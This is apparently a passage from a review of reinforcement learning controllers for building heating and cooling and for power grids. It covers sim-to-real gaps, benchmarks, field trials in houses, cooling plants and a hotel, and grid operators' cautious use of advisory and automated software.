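The simulated occupants who override the thermostat in CityLearn are modeled on winter records from homes in Quebec. Nweye and colleagues say other climates need further study. An agent that learned how far it can lower the temperature in those homes may cause many more overrides where people are older, less used to the cold or at home all day.

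A building also changes after the agent's training ends. A worn heat pump delivers less heat for the same control signal, so the room gets too cold. Better windows keep more heat in, so an agent that still heats for the old ones can overheat the room.

In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) trained an agent on one simulated zone (a room or group of rooms with its own thermostat) and tested it on a zone with different thermal properties. They scored it by a cost in euros that combined energy, discomfort and running the equipment at its limits. The agent's cost was about 27% of the cost of a fixed thermostat setting on the original zone and about 82% on the changed zone, so it still did better than the thermostat but lost most of its advantage. The result covers only one changed zone, and we can't tell from the combined cost how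 much of the increase was discomfort.

Extreme weather can also cause failures, because it is rare in the records on which agents train. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (Jang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent, trained in a dry climate, that responds to a humid heatwave by raising the indoor temperature. This would be uncomfortable and could endanger the occupants' health.

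### Limits that nobody modelled

If a simulator doesn't calculate a quantity, neither the reward nor a safety filter can keep it within safe limits. CityLearn v2 doesn't model indoor humidity or air quality. An air conditioner removes moisture while it runs, so an agent that saves energy by running it less can keep the temperature within the allowed range but leave the rooms damp.

Hourly averages hide frequent switching as well as short peaks in power. A CityLearn agent may request any share of the heat pump's maximum power, such as 5%. Many real heat pumps can't run steadily at such a low level and have to switch on and off instead, which wears out the compressor.

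Nweye and Nagy found behaviour of this kind in their own agents. One kept sending a battery discharge commands for almost four days although it was already at its lowest permitted charge. CityLearn doesn't penalise commands that have no effect, so training did not discourage them. The commands were harmless in the simulator, but an agent that behaves this way needs checking before anyone connects it to a real battery.

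### Nine challenges and how to test them

*Real-world challenges for multi-agent reinforcement learning in grid-interactive buildings* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2021) adapts a general list of nine obstacles to real-world reinforcement learning and proposes simulator tests for most of them.

| Challenge | Proposed test or response |
|---|---|
| Learning on the live system from little data | Start with an untrained agent and show it only some of the data |
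| Delayed effects of actions | Compare light buildings with heavy ones, which respond more slowly |
| Many measurements and actions | Add rooms or buildings |
| Limits that the agent should rarely or never break | Count violations both during learning and afterwards |
| Faulty measurements and changing buildings | Add noise and gaps, then change the insulation, equipment, occupants or climate |
| Several goals, or badly specified ones | Score each goal separately |
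| Slow computing or communication | Delay the actions by one or more steps |
| Learning from recorded data | Supply records of different lengths from a known controller |
| Decisions that building managers can understand | Prefer algorithms that are easy to explain, even if they perform less well |

These tests would catch many of the failures described above, but only those that somebody thinks to simulate. The paper reports results from only one of these tests, on learning from recorded data.

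Several obstacles have little to do with learning. *Practical challenges of model predictive control (MPC)*, a Berkeley Lab paper on small and medium commercial buildings, reports difficulties with choosing sites, automating modelling, dealing with users and managing errors.

### A finer simulator in place of reality

Jang and colleagues estimated the transfer gap without using a real building. They trained agents in Sinergym with hourly steps, then tested them in the same simulator with 15-minute steps, which they treated as closer to reality. The agents still chose one action per hour. The tests covered ordinary Arizona weather and five extreme patterns, including a drought, a humid heatwave and a cold snap.

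The ordinary PPO agent's reward was on average 8.5% lower in the finer simulator. Agents trained in randomly varied weather lost about 7%. The best method, which Jang and colleagues call ActivePLR, lost 3.1%. It searches for weather in which the agent's neural network is most uncertain, while staying fairly close to normal conditions. The rule-based controller lost little or nothing, but its reward was lower than the learned controllers' in both versions.

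The experiment shows that a small change in the simulation can hurt a trained agent, but it can't measure the gap between simulation and a real building. Both versions used EnergyPlus with the same description of the building, so any mistake in the description affected both, and the comparison couldn't reveal it. Neither version included a faulty thermometer or a window left open. The percentages also refer to a reward that combines energy and comfort, so an 8.5% drop could mean a higher bill, colder rooms or both.

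*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) proposes an affordable physical test platform for measuring the gap between simulation and real equipment. The platform would include real sensor faults and delays, but not the occupants or slow thermal behaviour of a full-sized building.

### Building2Building

A policy that works in many different simulated buildings may also cope with a real one that differs from all of them. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026) calls models that transfer from building to building "arguably the largest unsolved problem" in the field. Earlier simulators offered too few buildings to study this transfer well. For *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 6,000 buildings for EnergyPlus, 1,000 each of six types: houses, restaurants, warehouses, shops, small offices and medium offices. The houses resemble those of Quebec, and the other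 buildings cover 16 locations in North America.

The benchmark has four kinds of transfer test. The agent may face a new goal in the same building, a building of the same type with a different climate or insulation, a different set of controls, or a different type of building.

The main baseline is a reactive controller, modelled on professional guidelines, that adjusts the airflow and air temperature according to the current error. Taboga and colleagues also trained a separate PPO agent for each of eight test buildings of each type. When the only goal was a constant temperature, the agents beat the reactive controller in 34 of 96 cases, counting each building once in each of two seasons. They won no cases in the shops, and in the houses they won all eight in one season and none in the other. Each agent was tested on the building where it had trained, so the losses come from the difficulty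 of training, not from transfer to new buildings.

Taboga and colleagues tested transfer on 100 houses that were not in the training set. They compared specialists, each trained on one test house, with two general agents trained on many other houses, one of which also received facts such as floor area and year of construction. The specialists did best by a wide margin. The extra facts helped, but didn't close the gap.

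Both general agents kept most houses near the target temperature but failed in a few. For safety, those failures matter more than the median result. The specialist agents had no such failures, but each needs an accurate model of its own house.

A reward that works in one building can also produce an unsafe policy in another. When Taboga and colleagues put a high weight on energy, the agent in a small office switched the heating and cooling off completely. The same weight hardly changed the temperatures in a medium office, even though the team had scaled the energy term to each building.

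All 6,000 buildings are simulated, so success in this benchmark would show that a policy can handle the kinds of variation the generator produces. The benchmark does not test how a policy handles physics that EnergyPlus leaves out.

### Training over varied simulators

Domain randomisation means training an agent in many versions of a simulator with different properties. If ξ stands for the properties of a building and p for the distribution from which training draws them, the agent maximises

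E_{ξ∼p} [ J_R(π, ξ) ]

Like a budget for the average month, this average over buildings can hide a failure in one of them.

Choosing p is difficult because, as Boitel and Zhang explain, an agent trained on too narrow a range doesn't generalise, while too broad a range makes training unstable. In tests by Jang and colleagues, training on random weather did not improve on ordinary training, perhaps because much of that weather was unrealistic. The ordinary agent's reward was 8% higher in normal weather, and in extreme weather the randomly trained agent only matched the rule-based controller. ActivePLR did better, with 15% fewer uncomfortable days than the ordinary agent across all six weather patterns.

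Boitel and Zhang varied 25 properties of a zone and its heating system together, so that the combinations stayed realistic. Their agent's cost was 51% lower than the ordinary agent's on the changed zone but 9% higher on the original zone, which the ordinary agent already suited. On the changed zone, their agent's cost was still 47% higher than that of model predictive control with an exact model of the zone.

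The method gives the agent less practice with undersized heating and poor insulation, the conditions in which temperature limits are hardest to meet. It favours training zones where the agent already earns a high reward, with a bonus for unfamiliar ones, and avoids zones that a fixed thermostat can't keep comfortable. This makes training more stable but prepares the agent less well for safety. As a safeguard, the agent can only adjust the thermostat setting within a comfortable range, and the existing controls handle everything else.

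### Recorded data, other buildings and learning on site

An agent can also learn from a building's own records, which avoids the simulator's errors. But the records cover only what the old controller did. If that controller never let the rooms get cold, the records don't show how quickly cold rooms warm up again, and the agent can't experiment to find out.

In the 2021 experiment, Nweye, Nagy and their co-authors found that longer training on a rule-based controller's decisions helped when the rules were well tuned, but risked making the agents worse when the rules were simplified. They had expected longer training to help. The experiment measured energy use in a version of CityLearn that guarantees comfort, so it did not test whether such agents respect a temperature limit.

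Another approach is to retrain an agent from a similar building. This saves data and computing time, but similar designs don't always give similar results. Nweye and colleagues trained battery agents with the same reward in simulated neighbourhoods in three American states. The agents cut daily peaks by an average of 42% in Texas and 8% in California, but those in Vermont didn't learn to shift demand at all, so the training method didn't transfer even when the agents were trained locally.

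The last option is for the controller to adapt after installation. Boitel and Zhang trained an agent with a memory of recent measurements, which lets it adjust to an unfamiliar building without further training. The controller in *From Data to Valves* (2026) uses no simulator for its learning agent. It updates the agent every night from the building's data and keeps the agent's actions within a fixed set of bounds, called a safety envelope.

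A controller that keeps learning on site can adapt to changes in the equipment and the occupants' habits. But its policy may then differ from the one that passed the test, so the bounds have to be safe for any policy it might learn.

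## What have trials in real buildings shown?

Few learned controllers have run a real building. The 11% figure that *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites comes from a 2020 survey by Wang and Hong. A newer review, *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), gathered 104 papers on field trials of either method. By one estimate based on that review, about 4% of research on such controllers has reached real buildings. The two percentages cover different sets of papers, so they don't show a decline.

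Trials in homes are especially scarce. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, knew of only four earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning for home heating and cooling, which lasted 43 days in total. That count appears to leave out a four-week trial in eight homes, described in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026). Even with that trial included, the total length of all published home trials is less than one winter.

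### Two cooling plants

The best-documented commercial trials are several years old. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two cooling plants by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, a reinforcement learning agent chose up to 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run.

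The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent learned from the plant's own data and retrained every day. Records from the conventional controller were poor training data because its fixed rules rarely varied the settings, and the neural network learned to ignore those settings. The team got better results by training only on data from the days when the agent controlled the plant, although there was only about a tenth as much of it.

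The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. It could always meet the limits on actions, because it discarded any candidate that broke one. For the measurements, ten neural networks predicted what each action would lead to, and the agent kept only actions that satisfied

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, and u is the limit. If σ matched the true size of the errors and they followed a bell curve, an action that only just passed would still break the limit about 16% of the time. Ten networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

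The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could change the agent's actions. The conventional controller took over if no action passed the tests or if a violation exceeded a set tolerance, and staff could switch the agent off at any time. An operator then had to turn it back on by hand. Fixed rules decided how many chillers to run, since that choice required looking two hours ahead and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

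The agent and Trane's controller alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trial, which made it a stronger baseline than usual. The savings shrank in hot weather with a high cooling load, when the equipment ran near its capacity and the agent had fewer choices.

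The agent stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller. But during the trial the team relaxed limits that conflicted and left the agent no allowed action, as well as limits that ruled out actions the conventional controller took routinely. This was sensible, but it makes the safety record harder to interpret. The claim that occupants stayed as comfortable as before also rests on these limits, not on a survey of the occupants.

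In one case, a chiller's faulty temperature sensor read about 1.1 °C higher than the sensor on the shared pipe. The agent learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 8.3 °C, which produced water at the permitted maximum of 7.2 °C. This saved energy without breaking the limit. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 1.1 °C too warm until the agent adapted.

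### Agents that trained in a model of the building

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) tested an agent in an office building where water pipes in the concrete cool the rooms. According to Manjavacas and colleagues, the team first trained the agent in a simplified heat-flow model, then let it set the water temperature in the real building during the cooling season. The agent controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. This is a strong result, but a building manager can't tell from a percentage how far the rooms strayed from their target on the worst day.

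Manjavacas and colleagues ran a trial in an occupied three-storey house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, their agent set the heat pump's water temperature and the underfloor heating valves. Temperatures in the house mostly stayed within the ranges the occupants had chosen. The main exception was a bathroom and dressing area, which briefly exceeded its upper limit by less than 1 °C.

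This trial provides little evidence about whether the simulator's predictions were right, because it didn't test the agent in the cold weather where the simulation had shown a weakness. In the simulated winter, one bedroom fell up to 2 °C below its limit in the coldest months. The real trial took place in mild spring weather, when the usual problem was sunshine overheating rooms whose valves were already closed.

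The agent also needed more adjustment to the real house than the abstract's phrase "without additional online fine-tuning" suggests. Two measurements used in training were unavailable in the house, so the team retrained the agent without them. Humidity and sunlight readings differed from the simulated ones, so the team changed the simulator to match. The team then had to simulate steam from showers, which spread through the house when people left the bathroom door open. The trial is good evidence for training in a simulator that engineers correct with data from the building, but weaker evidence for training in one they build from plans alone.

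Some earlier agents for homes also trained in simulators. The table lists the four trials in Mulayim and colleagues' count.

| Trial | Days | Trained in a simulator? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test room in Leuven, 2016 | 3 | No | Lower peaks in the solar power sent to the grid |
| House in Knoxville, 2020 | 5 | Yes | 11–21% lower cost than a simulated baseline |
| Home inside a research building in Dübendorf, 2022 | 5 | Yes | 27% less energy than a measured baseline |
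| Home inside a research building in Dübendorf, 2025 | 30 | Yes | 26–32% less energy than a measured baseline, with no loss of comfort |

The Knoxville result depends on simulation both to train the agent and to estimate what the house would have cost to run without it. An error in that estimate could make it look as though the agent saved money when it did not.

*How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* describes a three-week trial in which an agent trained on a calibrated simulation cut costs by up to 39.6% while keeping comfort at a similar level.

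Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) report a less favourable result in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems*. They reproduced the electrical installations of four houses, each with a battery, solar panels, a controllable car charger and equipment that imitated the household's other demand. Simple rules, model predictive control (MPC) and an automatically generated decision tree had costs within 0.6% of each other. Reinforcement learning with a safety filter cost 25.5% more. The agent was still in training, so its eventual performance is unknown, but the result shows what an owner might pay while an agent learns on site, even if a filter keeps its actions safe.

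The agents in Madrid, Knoxville, Dübendorf and the office trained in models of those buildings, not in CityLearn, so their results don't validate CityLearn. Fonseca and colleagues' energy-community results for version 3 don't validate it either, because they come from simulations of rule-based controllers.

### Reinforcement learning and MPC in the same house

Mulayim and colleagues tested both methods in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana with an electric heat pump. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C for the rest of the day. Each controller chose the thermostat setting once an hour, and the manufacturer's controls ran the heat pump.

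Model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning used similar models of the house. Engineers fitted the MPC model in advance and left it unchanged. The reinforcement learning agent first used a month of records to learn to imitate the existing controller, then updated its model and priorities every night.

The trials were not side by side. MPC ran in February and March 2023, on days interleaved with ordinary thermostat control, and the agent ran in January and February 2025. To compare different winters, Mulayim and colleagues modelled daily electricity use as a straight line:

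E = b (9.8 − T_out)

where T_out is the day's average outdoor temperature in °C and b is the extra electricity for each degree of cold. The fitted values of b were 5.25 kWh per degree for the ordinary thermostat, 4.29 for MPC and 4.14 for the agent. On a day at −5 °C, the house would therefore use about 78, 63 and 61 kWh. The ratio of two slopes gives a saving that doesn't depend on the weather, provided that the straight line fits and the household behaved the same way in both winters.

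| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 4.4% to 30.9% | 2.6% to 38.4% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| People predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

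The agent appears to have saved slightly more than MPC, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Much of the agent's saving came from keeping the house colder. After the second adjustment, which removes the savings from lower indoor temperatures, about two-fifths of the agent's saving remains, compared with about three-fifths of MPC's.

The last row uses a standard formula to estimate the share of people who would find a room uncomfortable, and engineers usually accept up to 10%. MPC just met that standard and the agent didn't. Under the agent, the house was also 1.2 °C colder on average than the occupants had scheduled, which would have exceeded the budget of one degree per hour that McCarthy and colleagues set in CityLearn.

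Occupants reported discomfort three times while the agent was in charge. The first report came on the second day, after the agent had let the house get quite cold. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour. Even a controller that followed their schedule perfectly would not have prevented those two complaints.

The agent's main advantage was that it needed less labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new house would take six engineer-days with reinforcement learning and nine with MPC. But they add that a day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, which is several years of energy savings in a typical home. At that price, neither method is practical for ordinary houses without much more automation.

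Reinforcement learning has no clear lead in other field comparisons either. Mulayim and colleagues cite a test in a commercial building in which a form of predictive control saved just over 50% of energy and reinforcement learning saved 48%. In the four reproduced houses, model predictive control (MPC) cost less than the agent that was still learning.

### A valve controller that only gives advice

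The newest system, the agent in *From Data to Valves*, has recommended valve positions for 104 cooling units in a hotel since 19 September 2026, but the existing controls still operate the valves. Engineers call this shadow mode. It poses no risk to the guests, but it can't show how the agent's decisions would affect comfort or energy use.

The project's first version used a simulator that predicted each unit's behaviour by looking up similar moments in the hotel's records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot because the old controller had opened them for cooling. On some units, the simulator reproduced this pattern instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. On 26 of 45 units, it also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened. The second version therefore drops the simulator and learns only from recorded data.

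Fixed safety limits apply to every command. A valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so closing it from fully open takes at least 50 minutes. Another rule limits how often it can move. A unit can switch from shadow mode to real control after five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator approves it. It returns to shadow mode automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%.

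These rules protect the valves better than the guests. The limit on movement only slows a bad decision, since an agent can still close a valve in ten steps while the room heats up. And if a violation means an uncomfortable room, the automatic check would allow discomfort half of the time. An operator would need to set much stricter thresholds for the envelope to protect comfort.

Shadow mode has already revealed problems. For one type of unit, the agent's recommendations swung between fully open and fully closed. The fans in these units were off in 23% of the readings, but they were always on in the agent's training data. The paper presents its evidence as showing that the agent is fit to take control, and leaves any claim about savings to a future pilot.

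### How much of the safety came from the protection?

None of these trials ran the same agent with and without its protection, and running it without would have been hard to justify in an occupied building. Counts of interventions would also help show the protection's effect, but Luo and colleagues don't report how often the conventional controller took over, and Mulayim and colleagues don't report how often their minimum setting took effect. *From Data to Valves* does report that its limit on valve movement changed the recommendations by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

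The design of the cooling-plant agent shows that almost all of its safety came from the limits, the fixed rules and the conventional controller. Its reward was the energy it saved and did not include comfort, so without the limits the best policy would have been to cool as little as possible. Learning still contributed, because the agent's neural networks had to predict which actions would break a limit.

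In the Indiana house, the thermostat could not be set below 17 °C. Mulayim and colleagues write that this kept the house from ever reaching unsafe temperatures, but the house could still have fallen below 17 °C if the heat pump had failed or been unable to keep up. On one cold day, the agent generally kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' schedule, which would mean 16 to 17 °C at night. The minimum setting may well have prevented the agent from going lower.

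Above 17 °C, comfort depended on the agent and was less well protected. The agent was first trained to imitate the old controller so that it would start safely, but the old controller's records contained mostly constant temperatures, so the agent learned to give almost no weight to temperature. It then made the house cold, and learned from this to correct the error within about a day.

The agent's model of the house also drifted, and by the end it implied that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues argue that the agent still behaved reasonably because the model's heat-flow equations ruled out wild predictions. The existing thermostat helped too, because it controlled the heat pump directly. The agent could request a bad temperature but couldn't run the compressor in a way that damaged it.

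Communication and measurement failures interrupted the Indiana trial five times, for about seven days in total. If a command is lost but the software records it as carried out, an agent learning on site trains on an action that never happened, a risk that ordinary MPC doesn't have. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data for training.

In Madrid, even a poor controller would have been unlikely to let the house get cold in those two weeks, because the weather was mild and a heated floor cools slowly. The trial in eight homes had more explicit protection, since a conventional controller overrode any action that could have made the homes uncomfortable.

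Together, the trials suggest that agents can save energy in real buildings when conventional controls limit their actions and can take over if needed. The evidence that a learned policy keeps people comfortable by itself is much weaker, and the Indiana trial suggests otherwise.

### Savings that disappear into the next room

Many trials control only a few rooms, which can exaggerate the savings. If an agent lets one room get colder, heat flows in from the rooms around it, and their heating has to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, show how large this error can be. For one controlled room next to the rest of a building, with energy prices that change slowly,

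reported saving / true saving = 1 + K_in / K_out

K_in is the heat that flows between the room and the rest of the building per degree of temperature difference, and K_out is the same quantity for the room and the outdoors. If K_in is twice K_out, the reported saving is three times the true one. A room with no outside walls has a K_out of zero, so none of its reported saving is real.

Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a building in which an advanced controller ran one corner, a quarter of the floor area, for five cold days. That corner's heating cost fell by $1.83, but the rest of the building cost $1.21 more to heat, so the net saving was $0.62. In 46 of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, the controller ran only part of the building, and none of those 46 explicitly corrected for the effect on the rest.

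The trials in the two cooling plants and in the Indiana and Madrid houses avoid this problem, because the agent controlled the whole system. The Dübendorf trials took place in part of a larger building, so the error could affect their savings.

Heat from neighbouring rooms can make an agent look safer than it is. A room surrounded by heated rooms won't get very cold even if the agent turns its heating off. The same mistake in a detached house would be much more serious.

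### Too few days to see a rare failure

Short trials make even average savings uncertain. *From Data to Valves* calculates how long its planned pilot would need to run, based on how accurately its team can predict a hotel's normal energy use. Measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, with only 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving would take about four months. By that standard, a five-day trial can detect only a very large effect.

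Safety needs even more time, because serious failures are rare. Suppose an agent runs a house for 30 days without a dangerous failure. If the days are independent, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 9.5% a day, at 95% confidence:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

Lowering that upper bound to one failure in 1,000 days would take about 3,000 days without a failure, or 100 houses for a month each. A trial of 100 houses would cover only that month's weather. The cooling-plant trials ran mostly between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the Madrid trial missed the winter.

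Most of these studies also involve companies with a stake in the technology. Trane helped write the cooling-plant paper and supplied the controller that the agent was compared with. Five of the Madrid study's seven authors work for Georg Fischer, and the paper describes its controller as commercial. Mulayim's co-authors include employees of Trane and Bosch, although the paper declares no competing interests, and one of Ruddick's co-authors works at ABB. Researchers often need such partners to get access to equipment, and Mulayim's and Ruddick's papers both reported results unflattering to reinforcement learning.

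Unpublished trials are a bigger worry than bias in the published ones. Mulayim and colleagues first planned to use an existing algorithm, Gnu-RL, but found it unworkable in the house and had to modify it heavily. We know this because the replacement worked well enough to publish. A trial that a building owner stops after a cold weekend may never be published, so the published trials probably overstate how often learned controllers succeed.

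## What stands between grid simulators and control of a live grid?

Building owners have let learned agents run real equipment, at least for a few weeks. Whether a grid company could do the same depends on who controls its grid now and how much of that control they already leave to software.

### Who controls a grid today

Relays use local measurements to open a line's circuit breakers within a fraction of a second of a fault, without waiting for a decision from the control room. Over the next few seconds, generators automatically adjust their output to steady the frequency. Human operators work over minutes and hours. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of learned switching agents, lists three duties for them, which are to keep lines within their thermal limits, keep voltages in range, and balance generation with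 demand. Grid2Op's five-minute steps give an agent roughly the operators' job and leave out the faster automatic responses.

Much of that job concerns faults that haven't happened, because the N−1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. In the earlier example, three otherwise identical lines with limits of 100, 120 and 160 MW bring 270 MW to a city. If one fails, the other two share the load equally, so the one with the lower limit determines how much they can carry. If the second or third line fails, the 100 MW line is still in use, and the remaining pair can carry only 200 MW. The city therefore can't safely import more than 200 MW even when all three lines are working, and a local power station has to supply the other 70 MW all day, although no line is overloaded.

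That is a preventive measure. Lindner (2026), in a dissertation on German grids, examines curative measures, which start only after a failure. The local station could instead stand by and deliver its 70 MW within the few minutes the weakest line can survive at 135% of its limit. This saves money, but the response has to be fast and correct.

A simulator that doesn't enforce N−1 rewards agents for skipping preventive measures. If local power costs £50 more per megawatt-hour, the preventive measure costs £3,500 an hour, and an agent that skips it looks better until a line fails. van der Sar and colleagues tested agents that could act only when a line passed a set loading. On the 14-substation grid with no surprise outages, agents with a 99% threshold completed 93% of their episodes, while those with an 80% threshold completed 13%. But in the three-line example, a single fault can black out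 the city even when no line is loaded above 90%, so an operator who waited for 99% would be violating N−1.

The grid company would be legally responsible if a learned agent disconnected the wrong line. Mandatory standards in North America require a transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes and to staff the control room with certified people. EU rules on system operation require operators to analyse possible failures and prepare remedies.

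### Software that advises

An agent could recommend actions, carry them out after an operator approves, or act alone while operators watch. Most grid companies that use AI for congestion so far use it only to recommend actions.

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has gone further than most. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that suggests how to rearrange substations for the next day to relieve overloaded lines. It covers nine substations in part of the 110 kV grid, where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. The software calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement, including after the loss of each component, and keeps arrangements that stay safe for many hours. It then searches for daily plans that balance line loading against the amount of switching. TenneT's standard power flow software checks the selected plans, and an operator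 chooses among them. Relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%.

The method uses search and optimisation, with no reinforcement learning. TenneT still found that operators couldn't absorb a new set of plans every day, because they had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. The calculation was also slow. The first version therefore offers a fixed shortlist of plans, which the team revises perhaps once a month after discussing new ones with the operators. Operators would find it much harder to keep up with an agent that invents a different switching sequence every five minutes.

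*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, describes such tools as still in "assistance mode". In *Network Topology Optimisation*, Britain's National Energy System Operator likewise expects switching advice to become a daily part of operations, and it recommends that operators worldwide develop a shared tool. PJM runs the largest grid in the United States, and its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

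RTE's work on RL2Grid was done in simulation. None of the companies discussed here has reported letting a reinforcement learning agent switch lines or redispatch generators on a live transmission grid.

### Software that acts alone in Switzerland

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, lets AI act alone on a narrower task. It buys control energy to correct imbalances between production and consumption, and fast automatic reserves cost more than slower ones. Its Optimizer Autopilot, which does not use reinforcement learning either, forecasts the imbalance with machine learning and then uses optimisation to choose the cheapest mix of reserves.

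When the tool was introduced in May 2024, it only advised operators. They were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, so Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate (Swissgrid, 2026). The company then automated the decisions between January and May 2025. TenneT had also found that operators had too little attention to spare, and had responded by offering them fewer choices.

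| | Operators | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the forecast gap | 81 MW | 51 MW |
| Projected yearly cost | €256 million | €198 million |
| Use of slower reserves, relative to operators | 100 | 126 |
| Use of automatic reserves, relative to operators | 100 | 72 |

These figures come from a presentation by Swissgrid (2025), which also reports that the autopilot carries out 96% of activations. The autopilot buys earlier and in larger amounts, so when a forecast is wrong it more often has to buy in the opposite direction afterwards, but the savings outweigh that cost. Some of the improvement may have other causes. In a media release on the control energy market, Swissgrid (2026) reports that activations of automatic reserves fell by 22% from the first ten months of 2024 to the same months of 2025. It credits the AI only in part, since market participants had also improved their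 solar forecasts.

The task suits automation because the autopilot's ordinary mistakes cost money rather than endanger the grid. If it buys 50 MW too little, automatic reserves can cover the difference. No such reserve covers a mistaken switching action, which can overload another line within seconds. However, Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* warns that large or persistent imbalances can endanger the grid, and operators still supervise the autopilot.

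### What the Genesis Mission funds

The US Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The department's page on the grid, *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy*, lists reinforcement learning among the methods and sets targets of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by at least 10%. It reports no results. In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects across all fields, but selection doesn't commit it to fund them (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026).

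One project comes close to real-time control but would still only advise operators. Arizona State University and the University of California, San Diego plan an AI that assesses stresses such as extreme weather and suggests solutions, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026).

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year planning project to simulate what happens when new loads join the grid, with a goal of a billion scenarios in 24 hours. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that PJM uses a Google tool to review applications from new power stations and that the Texas operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. Engineers can check planning results for weeks before anyone builds anything, so success in planning is little evidence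 that an agent can be trusted to operate a circuit breaker.

### Secret models and rare disasters

Grid companies keep their network models private because the details would help an attacker and could expose generators' commercial positions. Outside researchers therefore train agents on artificial grids. Marchesini and colleagues propose that future benchmarks release real data, or more realistic artificial data, while protecting privacy. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned on one grid to adapt to another. They also point to a newer Grid2Op setting that varies the number of busbars in a substation, and they believe no study has used it yet. TenneT avoided the problem by building its tool in-house on its own models, but outsiders can't repeat its tests.

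Most of the harm on a grid comes from a few very bad days. Suppose an agent saves £100,000 a day, or £36.5 million a year, but raises the chance of a £5 billion blackout from once in 100 years to once in 50. The extra expected damage is £50 million a year, so the agent does more harm than good. Its operators would probably see decades of savings before the blackout.

Marchesini and colleagues want benchmarks to test the loss of every component, or to use an adversary that looks for each agent's weak points. Testing the loss of each line on its own is feasible. The 118-substation grid has 186 lines, so removing each one at every five-minute step of a year gives about 20 million cases, while removing every pair gives 1.8 billion. Each case needs further simulation to see how the agent responds.

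Current agents would fare badly. When an opponent disconnected lines, no agent that van der Sar and colleagues trained completed a single episode, and their best one kept the grid running for only 8.6% of the steps. A simpler "greedy" controller still outperformed their best agents. These results are partly due to the test, since another group found that losing certain lines makes this small grid almost impossible to operate. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest a more balanced opponent, which would make the scores more informative about the agents. But storms can disconnect critical lines on a real grid too. If no controller could have saved the grid, the failure is one of planning, and a benchmark should report such cases separately.

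### Nowhere to practise

The Madrid trial put only one house at risk, but a grid company can't easily cut off a region for an agent to practise on, because connected regions share one frequency and switching equipment in one place changes power flows elsewhere. TenneT's nine substations cover a small area but are still part of the larger grid.

Marchesini and colleagues recommend human supervision and feedback, which would limit the damage from a bad decision but wouldn't provide a safe place to make one. van der Sar and colleagues call for tests on larger and more realistic simulated grids. The Department of Energy offers physical test sites at two national laboratories, which could reveal faulty communications, slow switches and bad measurements but can't reproduce a disturbance that spreads across a continent.

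An agent can also run in shadow mode, as the hotel's valve controller does. This would expose absurd requests, but the company would still need a simulator to find out what a sensible-looking request would have done.

### Controllers that react alike

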